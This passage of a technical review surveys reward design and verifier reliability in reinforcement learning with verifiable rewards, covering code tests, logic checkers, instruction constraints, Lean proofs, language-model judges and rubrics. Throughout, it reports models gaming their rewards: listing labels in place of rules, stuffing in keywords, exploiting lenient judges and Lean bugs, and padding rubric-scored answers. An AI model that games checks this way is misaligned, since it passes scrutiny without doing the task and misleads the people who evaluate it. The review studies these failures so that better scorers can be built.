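In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested how much weak tests harm training, with a preregistered main analysis. The experiment used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 short Python problems from the MBPP collection. In five runs, a program earned reward for passing the original tests, about three per problem. In five otherwise identical runs, it had to pass the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per problem.

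Before training, 15.30% of the model's programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. During training, the average reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests. But when Zhang scored both groups with extra tests on 292 held-out problems, the models trained on the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher (upper confidence bound 0.75 points). Most of the additional training reward therefore came from easier scoring and had little effect on ability.

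The result is reassuring, but held-out accuracy in both groups rose by only 2 to 3 points on MBPP and less than 2 on the other benchmark, so there was little improvement for the weak tests to reduce.

The stricter tests were also sometimes wrong. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and found that 47.57% (uncertainty range 36% to 61%) were actually wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs and time limits.

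#### Finding the leaks before training

An audit of the untrained model predicted which problems would have false positives. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem and, among those that passed the original tests, calculated the share that failed the extra ones. Across problems, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with false positives during training. On the 77 problems that the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Two other small models gave similar results.

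The audit needs a stricter set of tests for comparison, and a designer who has one could train on it instead. The audit is more useful when the stricter tests are too slow or unreliable for training, because it shows where fixing the original tests would help most. In this experiment, fixing the tests for 18 problems would have removed about half of the false positives.

#### Why the leaks did little harm

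Right and wrong programs that pass in the same group get the same advantage, so the update doesn't favor the wrong ones. The wrong programs also had no trick in common, so learning to pass one problem with a particular bug doesn't help much on the next. On the problem with the largest persistent leak, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different, and a search for signs of deliberate cheating found none.

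False positives stayed at about 15% of rewarded programs throughout training. The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes, which suggests that the tests were rewarding existing errors and the policy wasn't learning new ones.

The short training may also help explain why false positives did not grow. The paper's counts work out to about 6,400 responses per run, or roughly three groups of eight for each problem, so training had few chances to reinforce a mistake specific to one problem. Zhang ran two other models for 800 steps and again found no growth in false positives, although only one of those tests was sensitive enough to be convincing. The results may not apply to larger models, longer programs or many passes over the same problems.

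#### Adding more tests

Adding tests catches more wrong programs only if the new tests check different things. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) found that the roughly 100 tests per problem in a large contest dataset were too similar, and built a training set with about 200 more varied ones.

Generated tests can also reject correct programs. On one problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), generated tests cut the false-positive rate from 20.28% to 3.00%, but the share of supposedly correct solutions that passed fell from 100% to 80.52%. Some of the rejected solutions may have been wrong, since a manual check suggested that the original tests had missed many subtleties. In a study of larger software tasks that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of the repair tests written by language models were defective. Running known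 correct solutions through new tests before training is therefore an easy and worthwhile check.

### Puzzles and logic problems

Checking a puzzle solution is often much easier than finding one, and a checker can cover every rule. In CountDown, the checker must confirm that an expression equals the target and uses only the given numbers. If it omits the second rule, the policy can pass every puzzle by writing only the target number.

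Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, applied this approach to mathematics. They removed one hypothesis from a theorem to make it false, then asked the policy for a counterexample, a case where the remaining hypotheses hold but the conclusion fails. A language model wrote a Python checker for each of the 4,707 altered theorems. One of the researchers judged 177 of the checkers' verdicts and agreed with 97.7% of them.

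Even accurate checks can combine into a flawed reward. One version of the reward gave 1 whenever the conclusion failed, even if the hypotheses didn't hold. Another gave 0.65 for a failed conclusion, up to 0.25 for satisfying the hypotheses, and 0.10 for format. After training with either version, the share of responses that made the conclusion fail had risen from 30% to about 60%, but the share that were complete counterexamples, which also satisfy the hypotheses, had risen only from 30% to 50%. About a tenth of the trained policy's responses therefore earned most or all of the reward while violating a hypothesis.

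Zouak and colleagues also tested the models on true theorems, a task outside the prompt set. The model trained without partial credit recognized 65% of them as true, compared with 34% for the model trained with it. The researchers attribute the difference to partial credit, but the reward with partial credit also subtracted 0.30 when the policy answered that no counterexample existed, and that penalty could plausibly have the same effect.

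#### A shortcut that works everywhere

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied a logic task whose checker did not test the main point of the problem. The prompt describes several trains and the direction each one goes. For example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. The policy has to find a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car".

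The checker applies the response to the trains in the prompt and tests only whether each gets the right label. A response that lists "train0 goes east, train1 goes west" therefore passes without stating a rule. Some less obvious responses had the form of a rule but named the individual cars.

To detect this, Helff and colleagues made a copy of each problem with new names for the trains and cars but the same colors and other properties. If train0 becomes t1, the red-car rule still gives the right label, but the list fails because it has no entry for t1. They call this an isomorphic check because the two problems have the same logical structure.

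They then trained the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model twice for about 500 steps, changing only the checker. With the original checker, scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the score on the original check kept rising while the score on the renamed problems leveled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 out of a maximum of 10. When the reward was based on the renamed problems, the gap stayed near zero. Each checker was used in only one run, but the result is strong evidence that rewarding the model with the original checker caused it to learn the shortcut.

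The evidence from released models is weaker. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano listed labels on 184 of the 250 hardest problems, while GPT-5 did so on one and GPT-4o on none. Helff and colleagues attribute the behavior to RLVR, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained these models, and two of the three Olmo models in the comparison never used the shortcut despite RLVR training.

Renaming also doesn't catch every response that fails to generalize. A policy could describe each eastbound train by its own combination of colors and lengths, and this list would pass because renaming leaves those properties unchanged. Testing the rule on new trains would catch many of these responses.

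The main difference from Zhang's experiment is probably that one shortcut, listing labels, worked on every logic problem. Each reward for listing labels made the model more likely to do it on the next problem, and on hard problems it was much easier than finding the rule. The weak MBPP tests instead accepted different mistakes on different problems. The experiments also used different models and tasks, so this comparison isn't conclusive, but it fits the theory of exploitable errors.

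Unit tests can also have a repeatable shortcut. If the prompt shows every test, a program can pass by storing the expected results and looking them up. Hiding some tests prevents this.

### Instruction constraints

Users often add constraints to a request, such as a minimum length or a word to include. A short program can check many of these, so they are convenient for RLVR. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) built training prompts by adding up to six such constraints to ordinary requests, leaving out combinations that contradict each other. The reward is a weighted sum over the constraints.

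They trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model this way and compared it with its starting point. IFEval tests constraint types used in training, and IFBench tests 58 new ones. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to judge the general quality of responses. The run in the last row also used a reward model.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
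| Constraint reward | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Constraint reward and reward model | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

The model got much better at following constraints, including new ones, but its responses got worse. In one example, the request was to find the most profitable price for a flower shop, using certain keywords and at least 972 words. The model just repeated the keywords in bold. This earns reward because the constraint checker doesn't test whether the response solves the problem, and the same shortcut works on most prompts.

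For the last row, Pyatkin and colleagues used a reward model to score every response that earned a positive constraint reward. A score above a threshold added 1 to the reward, and a lower score subtracted 0.5. This restored most of the lost quality but eliminated about three quarters of the improvement on new constraints.

#### Meeting the constraint but not the request

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in five setups with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Training on constraints raised the average share of IFBench prompts passed from 26.98% to 44.93%, but a language model's rating of response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

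Some loss of quality is unavoidable, because a constraint can rule out the best response. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the starting model had already met the constraint, so much of the loss was unnecessary. A smaller study, *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), also found that responses became much shorter and less useful as the constraint reward rose.

The problem also appears in widely used models. When Yoon and colleagues required a response with exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4". This passed the checker but scored 2.00 for quality, compared with 9.33 for the model's response to the same request without the constraint.

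Yoon and colleagues used the frozen starting model to measure how likely a response would be if the prompt had no constraint. A list of keywords, for example, is an unlikely response to a question about flower prices. Rewarding high likelihood didn't work, because the policy learned to write long, repetitive text that was easy to predict. The researchers therefore set a range using two responses from the starting model, one written with the constraint and one without it. Responses within the range that meet at least one constraint get a small bonus, those below it get only the usual constraint reward, and those above it get nothing.

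With this method, the average IFBench score rose to 34.64% and quality stayed at 4.59, so the models kept less than half of the gain in constraint following. On the smallest model, any bonus from 0.001 to 1 preserved quality. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which may partly explain why the size of the bonus mattered little.

Another option is to check the remaining requirements with a language model. In *VerIF* (2025), keeping only the code checks lowered the score on a broader test of constraints from 72 to 59.

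#### Effects on other tasks

Training on constraints can also change how a model approaches mathematics. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* that this training made two models more likely to start with an answer instead of a step-by-step solution. The models then solved fewer competition problems, even with 32 attempts at each.

This also made later mathematics training harder. When Wei and colleagues switched a model from constraints to mathematics, the share of problems with both correct and wrong responses fell from 33.6% to 1.6% within 20 steps, leaving almost every group with zero variance. They trained each setup only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

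### Proofs in Lean

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A person or a language model translates a problem into a formal statement, and the policy then writes a proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. A valid proof gives far stronger evidence than unit tests because it covers every case of the formal statement.

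However, the kernel has no access to the original problem, so it can't detect a bad translation. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0. The equation a − b + b = a is true for all integers, but a translation that uses natural numbers makes it false, since 2 − 3 + 3 gives 3. Such a translation can also make a false claim about integers true, such as the claim that a − b is never negative.

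Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for faults in five popular collections of Lean problems. One Lean translation left out the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional. Another asked only for an inequality, although the original problem also asked when the two sides are equal. In a third, the hypotheses contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a short proof could establish any conclusion.

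The automatic checks produced 4,833 warnings, including 398 mechanically proven faults. These totals are not an estimate of how many problems are faulty, because they count some problems several times across different versions of the same collections, and many of the other warnings may be harmless.

Faulty statements can make a model's score too low or too high. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove, and two models that had solved none of them solved three and two of the corrected versions. In another collection, correcting statements that were too weak lowered the models' scores. In training, an impossible statement only wastes responses, but one that is too weak does more harm because it rewards proofs of something other than the intended problem. If many statements had contradictory hypotheses, a model could learn to look for the contradiction,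 a shortcut as repeatable as listing train labels.

Language models can help find bad translations, but people still have to check the results. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the faults, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. A more concrete test, from the audit prompt in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), is to try definitions on special cases and to prove or disprove special cases of the theorem. Trying a = 2 and b = 3 would expose both of the subtraction errors above.

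The software around the kernel can fail too. A bug in older versions of Lean allowed one command to report success without a complete proof, and at least three published solutions from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on that bug. A policy can also "prove" a statement by citing an added axiom that assumes that statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using a corrected version of Lean and checking which axioms each proof relies on, in both evaluation and the reward.

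## Using a language model as the scorer

Rules and tests work only if someone can write down in advance what a passing response looks like. Suppose a problem asks for the number of points where the diagonals of an n-sided polygon cross, and the reference answer is the binomial coefficient C(n, 4). Huang and colleagues found that a rule-based checker rejects the equivalent answer n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24. Someone could add a rule for binomials, but could then need another to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes". No set of rules covers a medical question with many good answers. Designers therefore use language models to score such responses, in four main ways.

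| Design | What the model reads | What it outputs | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with a reference | The reference answer and the policy's answer, often with the problem | A verdict, usually after written reasoning | 1 or 0 |
| Trained verifier | The same, or the policy's whole response | A verdict, with or without reasoning | 1 or 0 |
| Probability reward | The problem, the policy's reasoning and the reference answer | The probability of the reference answer | That probability |
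| Rubric judge | The problem, the response and a list of criteria | A verdict on each criterion | The weighted share of criteria met |

A probability reward uses the policy itself as the scorer. The other designs need a separate model, which takes up memory and slows training.

### Judges with a reference answer

A judge that has the reference answer only needs to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, without solving the problem itself. To see how much such a judge could improve on rules, Huang and colleagues collected 8,000 responses to problems from four mathematics datasets and had GPT-4o label them. Two people checked 1,000 labels, including some for science questions, and agreed with nearly all of them. The next table covers the study's strongest model, which has 32 billion parameters. It breaks down the recall figures given earlier (the share of correct answers accepted) by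 checker and adds precision.

| Checker | Precision, mathematics | Recall, mathematics | Precision, science | Recall, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL (mostly string matching) | 100% | 78–92% | 100% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 100% | 86–95% | 100% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 99–100% | 88–95% | 98% | 47% |

The rules almost never accept a wrong answer, even in science, but they reject some correct ones. Their recall averaged 92% on responses from two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and was higher for weaker models, probably because the problems that only strong models can solve tend to have more complicated answers.

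Language models often accept wrong responses, the opposite of a rule-based scorer's usual mistake of rejecting correct ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong responses on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A hybrid scorer, such as the one that uses TinyV, limits these errors by sending the model only the responses that the rules reject.

Huang and colleagues tested a hybrid of Math-Verify and a language-model judge by training Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR, a large set of mathematics problems. The judge was a general 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that compared the policy's answer with the reference answer in writing, then gave a boxed 1 or 0. The policy's average over six benchmarks was 41.0 before training, 55.0 after training with Math-Verify alone and 57.3 with the hybrid. The hybrid's largest gain over Math-Verify alone was 5.1 points,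 on AIME 2024. The judge added 25.7% to the training time, far more than TinyV's one-word verdicts did. These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, which inflates them all somewhat.

### Verifiers trained for the task

The small general judge missed about half of the correct answers that Math-Verify had rejected, so Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it. They took 1,000 problems, sampled eight responses to each from the 32-billion-parameter model and had GPT-4o label the responses. They then sampled verdicts from the judge and fine-tuned it on about 20,000 that agreed with GPT-4o's labels. On answers that Math-Verify had rejected, the judge's precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%.

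They also tried general-verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that another team had fine-tuned on data from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. In every hybrid, Math-Verify ran first. The table shows the results of training with each scorer. The first two columns are averages over the six mathematics benchmarks, and the last is accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

| Scorer | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | Trained on WebInstruct-Verified (science) |
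|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Math-Verify alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Hybrid with general judge | 57.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Hybrid with general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Hybrid with fine-tuned judge | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The 3.6-point science gain from general-verifier amounts to seven more correct answers. The poor results in the last row are more informative because they occurred on all three datasets.

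To find out why, Huang and colleagues approximated the oracle reward, the reward a perfect scorer would give, by having GPT-4o grade the policy's responses to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. On DeepScaleR, the training reward and the oracle reward stayed close until about step 450. The training reward then jumped, while the oracle reward fell steeply toward the end of the run and benchmark accuracy collapsed. Some judges can be led to approve empty or irrelevant responses, and the policy had learned to exploit this. The training and oracle rewards diverged at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and step 200 on the science questions.

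A different kind of trained verifier remained reliable during RL training. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to read the problem, the whole response and the reference answer, then output only "Correct" or "Incorrect". Their training set has 43,204 examples, based on responses from 15 language models. GPT-4o labeled every original response twice, and people checked the harder mathematics problems and any labels that disagreed. When Huang and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter version in their hybrid, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward at every step they reported. Accuracy on AIME 2024 reached 21.7% at step 550, compared with 15.3% for the best checkpoint trained with Math-Verify alone.

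They recommend verifiers that output a verdict directly (discriminative verifiers) over those that first write out their reasoning (generative verifiers). They argue that written reasoning gives a response more opportunity to influence the verdict. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written reasoning. The xVerify model was twice as large as the fine-tuned judge and was trained on responses from many models instead of one. Also, general-verifier writes out its reasoning and showed no sign of the problem in training. The variety of a verifier's training data may therefore matter as much as whether it writes out its reasoning.

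### Why test accuracy is a poor guide

In the same experiments, a verifier's accuracy on a fixed test was a poor predictor of its value in training. On the answers that Math-Verify had rejected, general-verifier had 90% precision and 86% recall, compared with 68% and 49% for the general judge, but the policies trained with them scored almost the same (57.0 and 57.3, respectively). The fine-tuned judge also had higher precision and recall than the general judge, but it failed in training.

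xVerify is another example. On its own test set, the 3-billion-parameter version was 97.1% accurate and Math-Verify was 65.9% accurate. As a training reward, according to Gupta and Joshi, xVerify improved on Math-Verify by only 0.8 points.

Part of the explanation is that the test exaggerates the difference by including multiple-choice and classification questions, which Math-Verify isn't designed for. On mathematics alone, the accuracies were 95.7% and 86.7%. The policy also adapts to the scorer. Gupta and Joshi report that policies learned to box their answers to satisfy Math-Verify, which removes many of the false negatives that xVerify would have fixed. The test responses came from models that had never trained with Math-Verify and so had not adapted to its conventions.

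Test accuracy can rule out a bad verifier. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges with 81% accuracy or less made the policy worse than it was before training, while judges with 92% or more improved it. But a test can't include the responses that a policy will write after hundreds of updates against the verifier. Huang and colleagues used a much better check, which was to have a stronger model grade a sample of the policy's responses throughout the run.

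### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

A designer can also compute the reward without a verdict. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2025) introduced VeriFree, a method in which the policy writes its reasoning and the trainer replaces the policy's final answer with the reference answer. The reward is the probability that the policy assigns to the reference answer after that reasoning.

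When only one answer string is correct, this reward has the same average as exact matching. Write z for the reasoning, y for the policy's answer and y* for the reference. An exact-match scorer gives 1 if y = y* and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\,\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\big]$$

Every term in the sum is zero except the one for y*, so the sum equals the probability of y*. For example, if the policy would write the reference answer 70% of the time after a given piece of reasoning, an exact-match scorer gives that reasoning a reward of 1 in 70% of samples and 0 in the rest. VeriFree gives it 0.7 every time. The average is the same, but the reward no longer depends on which answer is sampled, so the update is less noisy.

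The update has two parts:

$$\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\big]$$

The first gradient makes useful reasoning more likely, and the second makes the reference answer more likely after that reasoning. The probability in front scales both. Suppose the reasoning ends with 7 apples when the correct answer is 6. In VeriFree, the weight is then close to zero. Some earlier methods gave the second gradient full weight whatever the quality of the reasoning, so they trained the policy to write 6 after an argument for 7. Zhou and colleagues also subtract the average reward of the other responses in the group from the weight on the first gradient. They don't divide by the standard deviation, which would turn tiny differences in probability into full-size updates.

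Choosing where to insert the reference answer is difficult in practice because a tokenizer may split the same characters differently depending on what follows them. Cutting the text just after the opening answer tag can therefore produce tokens that the policy would never have written. This made training unstable, and Zhou and colleagues solved it by ending the reasoning one character earlier, before the tag's closing bracket.

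One experiment compared VeriFree with general-verifier by training three Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many fields. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 59.8% to 67.2% with VeriFree and to 65.9% with the verifier. Across all three model sizes on MMLU-Pro and a second broad test, the difference ranged from 0.1 points in the verifier's favor to 1.3 points in VeriFree's. VeriFree did about as well without a second model. Both tests are multiple-choice, so they don't measure how well either policy writes free-form answers.

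#### Several correct forms and long answers

Because VeriFree gives the same average reward as exact matching, it also shares exact matching's false negatives. Suppose the reference is 8/5 and, after correct reasoning, the policy writes 8/5 with probability 0.6 and 1.6 with probability 0.4. A perfect verifier would give an average reward of 1, while VeriFree gives 0.6 and so encourages the policy to use fractions. When Zhou and colleagues added other correct forms of each answer to a mathematics training set, results improved only slightly. The effect would probably be larger for answers in words, which have many more correct forms.

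Long answers are a bigger problem, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token's probability is 0.9, a six-token answer has a probability of 0.53 and a 30-token answer has a probability of 0.04. Zhou and colleagues kept only answers with fewer than seven tokens.

*RLPR* (2025) uses the mean token probability instead, which would be 0.9 for both answers. This makes long references usable, but the reward no longer equals the chance of an exact match. Suppose nine tokens of a ten-token answer each have a probability of 0.99, and the token that determines whether the answer is right has a probability of 0.01. The reward would be 0.89, although the chance of an exact match is only 0.009.

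Despite this weakness, the mean separates right and wrong answers well. Gupta and Joshi report that on general questions it ranked a correct response above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule-based verifier and 69% for a model-based one. The comparison puts verifiers that output only 1 or 0 at a disadvantage, because each tie counts as half a success. For example, a verifier that never accepted a wrong answer would score 61% if it accepted 22% of the correct ones. Gupta and Joshi also note that probability rewards still give too little credit to correct paraphrases.

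### Rubrics for open-ended responses

All three designs so far need a reference answer. For a request such as medical advice, a designer can instead write a rubric, which is a list of things that a good response to this particular prompt should do or avoid. A judge decides whether each criterion holds. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the reward

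$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where w_k is the weight of criterion k, and g_k is 1 if the judge decides that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Negative weights mark things to avoid. In their datasets every weight is positive, so the reward is just the weighted share of criteria met.

A rubric should be based on a good source, such as a reference answer. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which policies trained on rubrics written with a reference answer scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, while policies trained on rubrics written without one scored 32.0.

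#### Wrong verdicts

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science prompts, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models from different companies, which played no part in training, graded the same responses with the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, the team took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check and calculated the weighted share that all three panel models rejected.

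With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed much the same rise under the weak medical judge.

Part of the rise may not be exploitation. Once a policy stops improving, it deserves few new credits, but the judge's random mistakes continue and make up a growing share of the total. The rewards are more convincing evidence of exploitation. Under the weak judge, the training reward kept climbing while the panel's reward leveled off. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak medical judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge improved until the end.

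The most common error, about a third of the total, was marking a criterion with two requirements as met when the response satisfied only one. Other errors included giving credit for a claim that the response only implied, and accepting a response that was on the right topic but lacked the specific point. The strong judge made the same kinds of errors in similar proportions, but about one-seventh as many. Splitting compound criteria would be an easy improvement, though the study didn't test it.

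Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so the team also looked for a cheaper warning sign. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely those responses became without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judges, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward.

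#### Wrong rubrics

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse response if the rubric leaves something out. To distinguish this problem from incorrect verdicts, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare responses from before and after training with the strong medical judge. The panel favored the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but favored the original policy on 78.4% when it did not.

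On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The rubrics help explain this pattern, because about 90% of their weight was on things a response should contain and only 9% was on being correct or leaving things out. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead. The policy therefore earned more reward by adding material, and its responses became longer and contained more false claims.

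A better judge cut the loss in overall quality in medicine from 2.26 to 0.95 points, but it couldn't penalize faults that the rubric didn't mention. The study trained each setup only once and used language models instead of physicians for the final comparison. Still, the reversal is too large to dismiss as noise in the panel's preferences.

Adding up weighted criteria can also favor a response that misses the most important one. Suppose one critical criterion has a weight of 5 and ten minor ones have a weight of 1 each. A response that misses the critical criterion but meets all the minor ones scores 10/15, while one that meets the critical criterion and four minor ones scores 9/15. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this problem when training a model to answer medical questions. One high-scoring response did not tell the user to call emergency services until 2,165 characters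 in. Training with a weighted sum raised rubric scores, but performance on separate criteria from physicians fell below that of the untrained model. Keeping the wording of the criteria but giving credit for a group only when the response met all of them recovered a third of the loss.

### Sending checkable criteria to programs

Many rubrics mix criteria that need judgment with ones a program could check, such as whether a response gives the right date. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) score the two kinds separately in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, which covers tasks that combine images and text. For a checkable criterion, a language model extracts the relevant value from the response, and a deterministic function compares it with the reference. For any other criterion, a judge compares the response with a written reference and gives 0, 0.5 or 1.

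The extractor never gets the reference value, because it might copy that value instead of finding what the response stated. Neither the extractor nor the judge gets the image, since either could work out an answer that the response had left out. The extractor also has to return a value such as a time or a position. If it could return "true" for "the response correctly describes the man's hat", the deterministic function would only be checking the extractor's judgment.

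If a response fails one essential criterion, or only partly meets two, its whole reward is zero. Before applying this rule, Yu and colleagues rescale the scores within each group to make small differences count, which can leave a nearly perfect response with no reward. Suppose a task has two essential passages to transcribe, and the worst response in the group gets 97% similarity on both while the best gets 99%. If the passing threshold is below 97%, rescaling turns 0.97 into 0.5 and 0.99 into 1. The weaker response then counts as only partly meeting two essential criteria, so its reward is zero.

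With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method beat ordinary RLVR on all three training sets, by an average of 1.3, 1.7 and 0.8 points across 15 benchmarks. The method both adds criteria and changes how they are scored, so these gains don't isolate the effect of the separate scoring. The team's audits of the scorer are more direct evidence, because using deterministic comparisons and hiding the references and images reduced false positives (responses that passed but should have failed) without making the scorer less accurate overall.

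## What scorer errors do to training

A scorer's error rate does not reliably predict how much its errors harm training. Zhang's leaky tests rewarded wrong programs throughout training with almost no effect on ability, while the logic checker that Helff and colleagues studied and the fine-tuned judge that Huang and colleagues trained with both caused their policies to learn the wrong behavior. The main difference is whether the policy can learn to cause the error. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the response is correct, so the policy can't learn to cause one. The chance of a systematic error depends on some other property of the response, such as a keyword, so the policy may learn to trigger or avoid the error.

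### Random errors weaken the signal

Let a be the false-positive rate and b the false-negative rate. A correct response then earns 1 − b on average, and a wrong one earns a. If r is the scorer's reward and r* is the oracle reward,

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = a + (1-a-b)\,r^*$$

Every response gets the same a on average, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. What remains is the oracle advantage multiplied by

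$$J = 1-a-b$$

This number, called Youden's index, is the share of correct responses that the scorer accepts minus the share of wrong ones that it accepts.

Suppose a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, so J = 0.7. A correct response gets an average reward of 0.8, and a wrong one gets 0.1. If half of a group is correct, the mean is 0.45, so correct responses average 0.35 above it and wrong ones 0.35 below it. With a perfect scorer, both gaps would be 0.5. The average update still points in the right direction but is 70% as large as it would be with a perfect scorer.

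This result is exact when the algorithm only subtracts the mean, as Dr. GRPO does. Also dividing by the standard deviation changes it, because false positives add variation to the rewards on hard problems. In a very large group, the average advantage of correct responses then exceeds that of wrong ones by J/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of responses that the scorer accepts. The next table gives this gap for the same error rates.

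| Responses that are correct | Accepted responses that are correct | Gap, perfect scorer | Gap, a = 0.1 and b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| 10% | 47% | 3.33 | 1.86 |
| 1% | 7% | 10.05 | 2.26 |

On a problem that the policy solves 1% of the time, only about one accepted response in 13 is correct, and the gap is less than a quarter of what it would be without scorer errors. The same random errors therefore do the most harm on the hardest problems.

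### Speed or destination

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) calculates what happens when training repeats this update many times. If J is positive, the probability of a wrong response keeps falling toward zero. If J is zero, training has no consistent direction. If J is negative, wrong responses come to dominate. In this analysis, as long as J is positive, random scorer errors slow learning but don't change the final result.

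To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 10,239 Python problems. They treated a test suite's verdicts as correct and randomly flipped some of them. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run, with no KL penalty. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| False positives | False negatives | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
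| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning matches the prediction in every row. The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly severe. Rad and colleagues suggest that the token limit made it worse. A failing policy may write longer responses, and those that hit the limit add false negatives and lower J further.

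Accuracy was still rising when the runs stopped, so the experiment doesn't show that noisy and clean training eventually reach the same accuracy. Slower learning means a worse model after a fixed number of steps. Rad and colleagues show that with a KL penalty, the reward and the penalty balance at a point that depends on J, so even unlimited training wouldn't close the gap.

False positives also did more harm than false negatives at the same J of 0.3. Rad and colleagues connect this to their formula for late training, but that formula favors the run without false negatives. Early training explains the result better. With 70% false positives, about 74% of responses earn a reward at first, and dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the gap between correct and wrong responses. With 70% false negatives, few responses earn a reward, and almost all of those are correct. If every problem started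 with a pass rate of 12.8%, the average update in a group of eight would be about 25% larger with the false negatives than with the false positives.

Scorer errors do more harm in other training setups. Gupta and Joshi cite a study with a fixed number of epochs, a KL penalty and no clipping, in which random flips reduced performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Restoring the clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test, so the errors weren't the only cause of the drop.

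### Flipping a group or a single response

The formula for J treats errors on different responses as interchangeable, but GRPO compares responses within a group, so how the errors are distributed across responses matters. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) studied this with 374 MBPP training problems with three tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed, with a penalty of −0.25 for a response without a code block.

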